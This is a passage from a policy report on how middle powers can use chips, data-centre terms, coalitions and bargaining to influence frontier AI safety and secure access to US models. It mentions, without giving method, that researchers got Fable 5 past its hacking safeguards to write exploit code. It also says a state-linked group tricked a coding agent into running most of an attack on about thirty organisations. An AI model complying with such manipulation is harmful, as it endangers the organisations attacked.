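Random recalls would be harder to prepare for. BIS would name particular chips, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an operator with 10,000 chips had secretly moved 500, a recall of 50 would catch at least one missing chip about 92% of the time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study in which about 0.45% of chips needed replacing each year, so 50 recalls would only about double the usual disruption.

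Knowing where chips are does little to establish safety, which depends on what the chips are doing. Large training runs are conspicuous because they need so many chips. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations needs roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy but not what it was computing.

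Developers may also need less hardware in future. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within reach of widely available hardware. None of these checks shows whether a model is dangerous, which requires testing the model itself.

### The American tracking bill

The US Congress is close to requiring some of these checks. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, and by 9 December it was in the same defence bill as the MATCH Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

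The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose inspections, company declarations or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft left open what would happen if users sent false signals.

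The bill is meant to keep chips out of China and includes no safety tests. It would still matter to middle powers, because many of the chips are on their territory. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting random recalls in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The results would go to Washington, and a host government could reasonably ask for a copy in return for letting inspectors in. The results would show the government how much computing power it hosts and who owns it, which it would need to know before setting its own safety terms.

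### Safety terms for data centres

A country that hosts a data centre doesn't need a scarce product to regulate it. It can attach conditions to planning permission or a grid connection, and its officials can visit the site. Belfield's list of rules for frontier developers would transfer fairly well to data centres. The host could require operators to give notice of large training runs, provide usage reports and protect models against theft. The rule on theft especially suits a host, which can vet staff and help guard the site. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop organised cybercriminals.

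The United States already sets terms for data centres abroad. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign operators with a special American authorisation to receive chips must keep inventories and report twice a year. The defence bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. A host's safety terms would therefore apply alongside American rules about who may use the same machines.

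A host's leverage is limited because companies can build elsewhere. A single host that asked for much more than its neighbours would probably lose the investment. A developer could also train its model at home and use the foreign site only to answer customers' questions, so the host would see the demand for the model but not how the developer built or tested it. Terms on theft and reporting would be less vulnerable to both problems than a demand to approve training runs.

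### Neutral inspection of a US-China agreement

The United States and China have no agreement to limit frontier AI, but several groups have designed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would cap the scale of training and ban some research. Verification is central to the proposal because the two governments do not trust each other. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. A report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) called for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

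Here the two great powers would accept the limits, and middle powers would supply inspectors, laboratories and landmark servers. Belfield points out that many stages of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could therefore help estimate how many advanced chips exist. If the factories' machines could have made a million processors and the two great powers had declared 800,000, inspectors would know to look for the rest.

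In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to assess everything it knew about a country. An AI inspectorate would need similar freedom to look beyond declared sites.

China would have good reason to doubt inspectors from countries that enforce American export controls against it. It is also suspicious of checks built into American chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20. Mixed inspection teams might help, as might equipment that both sides could take apart. But middle powers can offer neutral inspection only once the United States and China want it. They can prepare by building up expertise now,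 though a chokepoint gives them little power to bring about the agreement.

### One licence from application to breach

Suppose a Taiwanese chipmaker applies to the Dutch government for a licence to import ten EUV machines, and the government wants frontier model developers to give an independent institute four weeks of access to each model before release.

The Dutch could write a safety condition into the licence and make the chipmaker pass it on to Nvidia, the cloud companies and finally the developers, but the condition could fail at each contract along the way. It would be simpler to approach the few developers that matter and offer to issue the licence once they sign an undertaking. They have a reason to sign because they want the chips, though only some of them will get processors made on the licensed machines.

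The institute can easily check the basic promise, because it knows whether it has received a model. It doesn't know whether the company later changed the model or is using a stronger one internally. Usage reports from data centres would help a little. If they showed that 30,000 chips had run together for three months and no new model had arrived, the institute could ask the company why.

Suppose that a year later one developer releases a model untested. The ten machines are already in Taiwan. The Dutch can refuse the next export licence or stop servicing the machines, but either step first hurts ASML and the chipmaker, along with every developer that kept its promise. The developer that broke its promise may not notice a shortage for a year or more. If Washington sides with that developer, it can cut off ASML's American parts long before then, and the Dutch would probably give in first.

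The arrangement could still work if Washington did not mind it. Developers already give some institutes access voluntarily, and four weeks is a small burden for them. A Dutch government that offered faster licensing in return for a written commitment might get one. It would have to define "release" and "model" carefully, because the United States and Japan fell out over a vague promise. If a developer refused, the Dutch would have few other ways to obtain the commitment.

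### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed using trade pressure on a much larger scale. In their plan, middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, including the United States and China. It works in these steps:

1. Countries sign a binding treaty, which takes effect once members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
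2. Members accept limits on AI research and a system for verifying them, such as the one in MIRI's draft agreement.
3. They restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them.
4. If a country crosses an agreed red line, all members respond together, first with tighter controls and then with sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation.
5. In extreme cases, members may treat dangerous AI research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.
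6. As the coalition grows, staying outside costs more, until one superpower joins and the other has to follow.

The plan assumes that whoever first automates AI research will gain a lead that only grows, and may then dominate everyone else or lose control of the technology. Unlike nuclear rivals, the losers could not deter the winner. Without the plan, middle powers could only ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their independence after winning, a choice called the "Vassal's Wager". The plan also assumes that the coalition forms early enough, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous losses to reach it.

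The countries with the chokepoints could not meet the treaty's threshold for entry into force alone. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea together produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, or several countries as large as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, to join.

The last resort is also hard to believe, since the United States and China have nuclear weapons and many likely members depend on American forces for their defence. The economic steps are more plausible, because jointly halting supplies of Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory would hurt far more than halting any one of them.

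But the United States could offer each member a separate deal. Suppose retaliation costs each of ten members $3 billion a month and Washington offers one an exemption. The country that accepts saves the money. If the other nine succeed, it is as safe from superintelligence as they are, and if they fail, it is on better terms with the winner. Every member can see this, and each defection makes the next more tempting.

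A co-author has acknowledged that the first version did not address this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Those penalties are hard to rely on, because the remaining members would have to impose them while under pressure themselves. His stronger reply is that a government convinced that superintelligence would mean extinction, or at best permanent subordination to the United States, would be difficult to buy off.

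*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause goes against a country's interests. A simplified example with invented figures shows how belief in the danger can make a pause more attractive than racing. Suppose a superpower values winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, a verified pause by both sides at 50 and catastrophe at zero. If it has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 60 when there is no risk of catastrophe, and a pause becomes better once that risk exceeds one in six. If it is sure of winning, the risk has to exceed one half. This fits the proposal's warning about timing, since a country that thinks it is about to win is the hardest to stop.

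So the coalition needs governments that already take the danger very seriously, and the trade penalties cannot create that belief. ControlAI's founder argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true, but governments disagree about how likely that is, and some think the greater danger is that a rival will build superintelligence first.

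An essay from Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite course. It predicts that American companies will build superintelligence and advises the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China, using Washington's need for them as leverage. A country that does this has less reason to defect, because it is already on the American side. But it would help speed up the race that the coalition was meant to stop, and it would have to secure its terms before the United States stopped needing its help.

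## Access to frontier models that another government can cut off

Forethought advises helping the United States against China in return for continued access to American AI. This only works if the United States keeps providing that access. In June 2026, American officials ended foreign access to two leading models in a single evening, cutting off companies and governments in allied countries without warning over a problem that had nothing to do with them.

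### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had spent the spring widening access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In early April it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen of the countries, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Canada and India. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also about to receive the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of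 Wider Release* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

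Accounts differ on how much notice the directive gave. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write at one point in *Sovereign by necessity* that it took effect in days, while Anthropic (2026) states in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it took effect immediately. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, so its version is more reliable, and customers had no notice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days from the order to 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

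The order may have left some foreign partners with more access than most accounts suggest. It named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so organisations that were using Mythos Preview could presumably continue. Winter-Levy and his co-authors, however, describe the order as ending all foreign access to Mythos.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports and requires no published rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the next administration withdrew that rule within months. The June letter was the first use of export controls against a model running as an online service. Woodward and Rogoyski note that foreign use of American software over the internet had not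 generally counted as an export.

Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a coalition of security experts made a similar argument. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check.

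Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. On 30 June the company was still talking to the government about access for its international partners. Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before. According to CyberScoop, this will probably make the model harder to use for defence. Foreign users therefore got back a slightly less useful product, on terms that Anthropic had settled with American officials. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else.

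### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished review framework

OpenAI came under gentler pressure in the same month. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said the government had requested the limited release. Stratfor reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred the public release, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. Either way, GPT-5.6 was unavailable to a company in Tokyo or Toronto. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

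Meanwhile, officials were working on a standing procedure. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, within a 30-day window. The order ruled out mandatory licences for new models, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section sets up a government benchmark for judging when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would also need.

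According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished the detailed framework in August and did not publish it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign government could therefore lose early access to a model under a rule it is not allowed to read. A Japanese technology column, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), reported that open-weight models fall outside the review. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not.

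Critics on the left and the right call this licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. The 1988 GATT test of voluntary measures would also make the limits on GPT-5.6's launch look compulsory, since OpenAI had just seen the order against Anthropic and had planned an open launch until officials asked for a limited one. But so far the evidence is two cases in one month, and OpenAI waited only twelve days for clearance.

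Few of these critics deny that a government may need to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts this, and Anthropic supports such a power if a law sets out a transparent process. The critics object to the secrecy and the lack of limits on officials' discretion. Foreign governments have even more reason to object, because they cannot vote for the officials or easily take them to court.

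### Why losing access is a safety problem

A country that loses access to frontier models loses economic output. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had to stop work partway through in June, including those that used the models through the large cloud platforms. The country also loses some of its protection against attackers, because the same models help defend hospitals, banks and power grids, and attackers do not need the US government's permission to act.

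AI has already made cyberattacks cheaper. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested models on a simulated attack against a company network. Over eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt.

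Attackers can rent a closed model under a false identity or download an open-weight one and remove its safeguards. In July 2026 the British and American governments' testing bodies measured how much attackers gain from an open-weight model by comparing Kimi K3, a Chinese one that had just been released, with the leading closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
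| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

These results suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than the term "near-frontier" implies. A defender with a closed model can therefore find and repair flaws that an attacker with Kimi K3 cannot yet exploit, and a country that loses access to the closed models loses that head start. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get weaker results than those in the table.

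A cut-off can also protect people. If Fable 5's safeguards had really failed, switching it off would have helped foreign hospitals as much as American banks. But Kimi K2.7 could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, so the order probably did very little to hinder attackers.

The 18-day shutdown probably also did little harm. Woodward and Rogoyski identify no attack that succeeded because of it, and stress that most intrusions still exploit unpatched software, default passwords and other basic weaknesses. A longer shutdown would be more serious. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. A country without access at that point would have to defend old software against attackers using such models, without being able to use them to check its own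 systems.

### What each response costs

The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model of its own, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a system with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three announcements as responses to Washington's order. Large models take much longer than a day or two to train, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and the marketing.

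Governments have several ways to reduce the risk. The costs below come mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski, and they are rough.

| Response | Approximate cost | What another government can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Train a national frontier model | $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres | Chips |
| Run an open-weight model at home | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Newer versions of the model |
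| Hold a reserve of chips | $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, installed | Replacements |
| Sign contracts for continuity | Little money | The model itself |
| Accept American terms | Limits on dealings with China | The model, if Washington changes its mind |

Building a national model gives a country the most complete protection against being cut off, but it is the least affordable option. The cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the centrepiece of Britain's public computing programme, draws about 5 megawatts. National projects also rarely end dependence on the United States. About 70% of those in one index have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

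Staying a few years behind the frontier is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or by a factor of about 23 over three years. From this effect alone, a model that needed $46 million of computing in 2023 would need about $2 million in 2026. Many governments save even more by adapting someone else's open-weight model for less than $10 million. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. These countries depend on China for future versions, but nobody can switch off the models they have already downloaded.

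Governments that turn to an open-weight model still need machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends at least 64 chips to serve it. A hundred such installations would need 6,400 chips, which would cost roughly $190 million to $320 million at the prices in the table. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the model themselves and regularly practise switching to it, because a hosting service can close as easily as an American developer's website. Governments could also limit the supply of new open-weight models. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing them. In July, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement defending open models.

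A stockpile of chips mainly makes sense as part of this fallback, since chips are useless without a model. Buying 10,000 chips costs $300 million to $500 million, and they lose value quickly as faster ones appear. A government would do better to use them every day for public services, and plan which work to drop in a crisis, than to keep them in storage for an emergency.

Contracts protect customers less than they seem to, because no clause can make a supplier deliver what export law forbids, and a supplier that obeys the law has not broken its promise in the usual sense. A customer can still negotiate for notice and help switching suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. Using different countries matters because in late June a customer who relied on both Anthropic and OpenAI could have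 gone without the newest model from either.

The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for better access. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has a framework with Washington for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. The bargain helps it obtain chips, but it did not exempt Emirati users from the June order, which applied to all foreign nationals.

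Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should focus on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they can compete and even lead. This is probably the best route to growth, but it makes secure access more important, because a country that has rebuilt its public services around a foreign model has more to lose if it is cut off.

### How this differs from 1986

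Japan was the seller in the 1986 semiconductor dispute, and the United States threatened to close its market to Japanese companies. That would have cost them a great deal of money, but they would have kept their chips, factories and other customers. In 2026 the United States sells frontier models and can withhold them. Foreign customers can use a closed model only through a remote connection, so they lose the model entirely when that connection ends.

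This pressure also works faster than the trade pressure on Japan did. More than a year passed between the American chipmakers' petition and the agreement with Japan, and Japanese officials could follow the legal deadlines and the votes in Congress. Anthropic's foreign customers learned of the order when the models stopped working.

Japan could give Washington what it wanted, but the complaint in June 2026 was about an American company's safeguards, so US allies had no concession to offer. Anthropic ended the dispute by building a new filter and cooperating closely with officials. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing.

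Both disputes hurt American customers, but the one in 2026 hurt them immediately. Computer makers took years to organise against the chip agreement, while American users of Fable 5 lost access on the first evening because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users. The loss of American access probably shortened the episode, but it may not happen again. If developers learn to verify nationality, Washington can cut off only foreign users, and few Americans will have a reason to complain. Restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations first was a step in that direction.

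Withholding a product pushes customers towards rivals. The chip shortage of the late 1980s, for example, helped South Korea's memory makers. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the same with AI. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. They published that figure less than three weeks after the order, so most of the rise probably had other causes, such as price. But the rise shows that many customers can switch if they have to.

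### Whether access can be bargained for

American officials have shown they are willing to treat some foreigners better than others. The withdrawn rule of January 2025 would have given eighteen close allies preferential access, and in June the Commerce Department took only two weeks to write an exemption for trusted partners. American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad and will lobby for their customers. But commercial interest did not prevent the June order, and the exemptions came only after it.

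A middle power could try to ensure that a cut-off would also hurt the United States, as Winter-Levy and his co-authors and Forethought advise. Forethought admits that this is hard and asks what the UK could realistically do if the United States denied it access. The dispute over ASML's machines suggests that Washington can retaliate against the supplier. Halting exports of machines or chemicals also takes months to hurt AI developers, while a country that loses a model feels it the same day. Control over these supplies may discourage a long cut-off, but it would do little to end a short one.

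Promises of access also have limits. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that these promises are never fully credible, and that AI makes the problem worse because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

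The June 2026 cutoff may prove an exception, since access returned within weeks. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later support this view.

A permanent guarantee is therefore unrealistic, but narrower terms look achievable. A government could ask for published reasons for any restriction, consultation beforehand, and a standing licence for named defenders such as its cybersecurity agency, hospitals and power companies. Granting the licence would require little from Washington, because Anthropic already requires its partners in fifteen countries to meet security conditions. It would also have covered the users whose loss of access matters most for safety. The text should say exactly when the licence lapses, because Washington's interpretation prevailed where the chip agreements with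 Japan and the Netherlands were vague.

### Asking for access and safety rules together

If a government asks Washington for both dependable access and stricter safety rules, Washington can offer one in place of the other. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to attach conditions to access, such as security commitments or limits on Chinese technology, and it could easily require a weaker AI law as well.

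An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose that losing American models would cost a country $2 billion a month, and that it values its own safety rules at $1 billion a month. If Washington makes access conditional on dropping the rules, the country is better off giving in. But if it has an open-weight fallback that replaces 60% of what it would lose, losing access would cost it only $0.8 billion a month, so it can refuse. A fallback is therefore useful in negotiations even if nobody cuts off access. Without one, asking for access probably weakens a state's bargaining position.

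Whether a safety rule conflicts with access also depends on what the rule does. Rules that require protecting models against theft, screening the users of dangerous features and reporting misuse make a country a safer place to send a powerful model, which strengthens its case for access. A rule that lets officials delay a release weakens that case, because the developer loses time.

The June order puts governments that want strict rules in an awkward position. On its face, it was the kind of act many of them call for, because a state stopped a release out of fear that the safeguards could fail. Anyone who wants states to have that power must accept occasionally losing a useful model. These governments can still object that the order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and that it came without published evidence. Access would be more predictable,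 and no less safe, if Washington agreed to publish its test for stopping a model and to apply it equally to American and foreign users with the same level of security.

The two requests are hardest to combine for models like Mythos 5, because a government would be asking for access to hacking abilities that it considers dangerous. It can do so consistently if it limits access to vetted defenders, but then most of its own companies would be excluded.

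## Alliances and joint action among middle powers

A country that asks Washington on its own for access to frontier models may have to give up part of its AI law to get it. Countries that ask together have more to offer, as long as they stay together. In 2026 a middle power could join a club led by the United States or China, form a coalition with other middle powers, or work through a forum that includes both great powers, such as the G20.

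### Clubs led by the United States and China

In 2022 the Biden administration proposed that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan coordinate their chip supplies with the United States, in a group that became known as Chip 4. Senior officials met by video in February 2023, but the group never adopted a charter, set up a secretariat or published any commitments. South Korea was the most hesitant member because Samsung and SK Hynix had large factories in China and sold much of their memory chip output there. Taiwan's disputed status also made a formal organisation awkward.

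Pax Silica, the current American initiative, has many more members. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from critical minerals to chips, data centres and models. The State Department held the initiative's first summit on 12 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. Norway became the fifteenth signatory in May 2026, and The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the earlier signatories. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama followed in June, when the total reached 24, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Several of these newer members matter more for minerals than for chips.

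The EU also joined Pax Silica in June. France had opposed this at first, which Brookings treats as a sign of divisions within Europe. The dispute was over by 3 June, when the member states' ambassadors approved the plan without discussion (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)). A senior Commission official then travelled to the United States to sign (Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026)), and the Commission announced the signature on 25 June. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) calls the process orderly but, by democratic standards, invisible, because the European Parliament held no debate beforehand and nobody published an impact assessment.

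The Commission signed while Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off under the American order of 12 June. Japan, South Korea and the UK had joined Pax Silica before that order, but membership did not prevent their users from losing access to the models too. It may still help a country obtain chips or minerals in a shortage.

Pax Silica places few formal obligations on its members. Paulic reports in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* that the declaration is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The EU therefore did not have to change its AI law to join. The Commission also obtained assurances that Pax Silica would not replace the G7's work on raw materials and economic security.

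In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that took a much stricter view (The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). According to Brookings, the letter was meant for the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American text, in June. It would tell them that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment, and that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

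The letter's main target is probably the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in Shanghai a year earlier, when he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Kazakhstan has joined both this organisation and Pax Silica, which makes it the obvious place to start if Washington wants to enforce exclusive membership.

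The draft never mentions China, however, and Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a joint project by Europe, Japan and South Korea unrelated to China. The difference between the declaration and the letter recalls the 1986 chip agreement, when Washington treated a loosely worded "expectation" as a promise. The United States could not sue a member over a non-binding declaration, but it could delay that member's chip licences. European governments that want to keep the looser reading would do well to ask for written confirmation of it before the letter arrives.

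Neither club is a promising place to seek stricter supervision of frontier developers, because each is led by the country that is home to the companies other members would want to supervise. Pax Silica gives its members regular contact with the American officials who decide on export licences. But a government that wants a say in how companies test their models would have to raise that subject itself, in a group the United States set up to secure supplies and compete with China.

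### What middle powers have proposed and agreed

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney argued for coalitions that form around one issue at a time (quoted in a paper on William Hague's website, 2026). The GATT case against Japan's chip controls partly fits this model, since the European Community brought the complaint alone but five other governments supported it with submissions. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

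In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work with France, Germany, Canada and others on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested after Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall announced an intention to share expertise, which is easier to agree on than joint spending or joint pressure on a developer.

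Public purchasing could be a much larger source of influence. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion worth of goods, services and works each year, or 13.6% of the EU's economic output. Spending 1% of that on jointly chosen AI systems would come to €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the whole gigafactory programme. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea each reserve a share of their purchases in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and open those purchases to one another's suppliers. World trade rules limit discrimination against other foreign suppliers, but such a scheme could try to use the rules' security exceptions.

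The EU has taken only a small step in this direction. In June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, under which public bodies would consider criteria other than price when they buy AI and cloud services. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases.

Defence offers a firmer precedent. Canada was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, the EU's programme for joint defence purchases, so Canadian companies can bid for the contracts. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* uses this to argue that Britain and Canada should work together to put AI into practical use.

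Shared computing has advanced furthest inside the EU, where the EU itself would provide roughly half of the public money for the gigafactories. But member states still compete over where the data centres will go and whose companies will benefit, and the first are not due to open until about mid-2028. Brookings suggests that governments and firms outside Japan could invest in Noetra, the Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to produce its first broad model around the 2028 financial year and a model for robots around 2030.

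Joint negotiation with the developers' home governments has the least evidence behind it. The most ambitious plan, the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty against superintelligence, remains a proposal.

| Scheme | Participants | Status in late 2026 | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | EU countries and private investors | Tender open since July | Funding terms, once contracts are signed |
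| Cloud and AI Development Act | EU countries | Proposed by the Commission in June | Nothing yet |
| SAFE defence purchases | EU countries, Canada | In operation | Rules on loans and bidding; not designed for frontier AI |
| Cooperation on AI security | UK, with France, Germany, Canada and others | Announced by a UK minister in April | Nothing in the announcement |
| Reciprocal AI procurement | Europe, Japan, South Korea | Proposed by Brookings | Nothing yet |
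| UK-Canada work on deployment | UK, Canada | Proposed by RUSI | Nothing yet |

The binding schemes in the table concern money, and none sets terms for a frontier developer. They could still contribute to safety indirectly. Governments that buy AI together could buy only models that have passed independent tests, so a developer that refused testing would lose sales. The buyers would need to agree on the tests and be willing to do without a popular model.

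### Why a separate deal is tempting

Coalitions that put pressure on a stronger country are hard to hold together because a member can leave and still share some of the benefits. Suppose, using invented figures, that five middle powers jointly ask the United States to require independent tests of frontier models and to guarantee the five countries access to those models. Safer models would be worth $7 billion a year to each country, even if it left the coalition, because everybody benefits when fewer models go wrong. Guaranteed access would be worth another $3 billion, but only to members.

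Washington resists by delaying chip licences, which costs each member $4 billion a year. It also privately offers each government an end to the delays and an access deal worth $1 billion a year if that government leaves the coalition. The coalition succeeds with four countries but not with one.

| One country's choice | The other four stay | The other four leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the coalition | $6 billion a year | Loss of $4 billion a year |
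| Take the separate deal | $8 billion a year | $1 billion a year |

If the other four stay, a country that stays gets $7 billion from safer models plus $3 billion, minus $4 billion in lost trade, for a total of $6 billion. A country that leaves still gets the $7 billion and adds the $1 billion deal, for a total of $8 billion. If the other four leave, a country that stays suffers the delays and gains nothing. Leaving is therefore the better choice whatever the others do. All five can work this out, so they all leave and get $1 billion each instead of the $6 billion each they would have had by staying.

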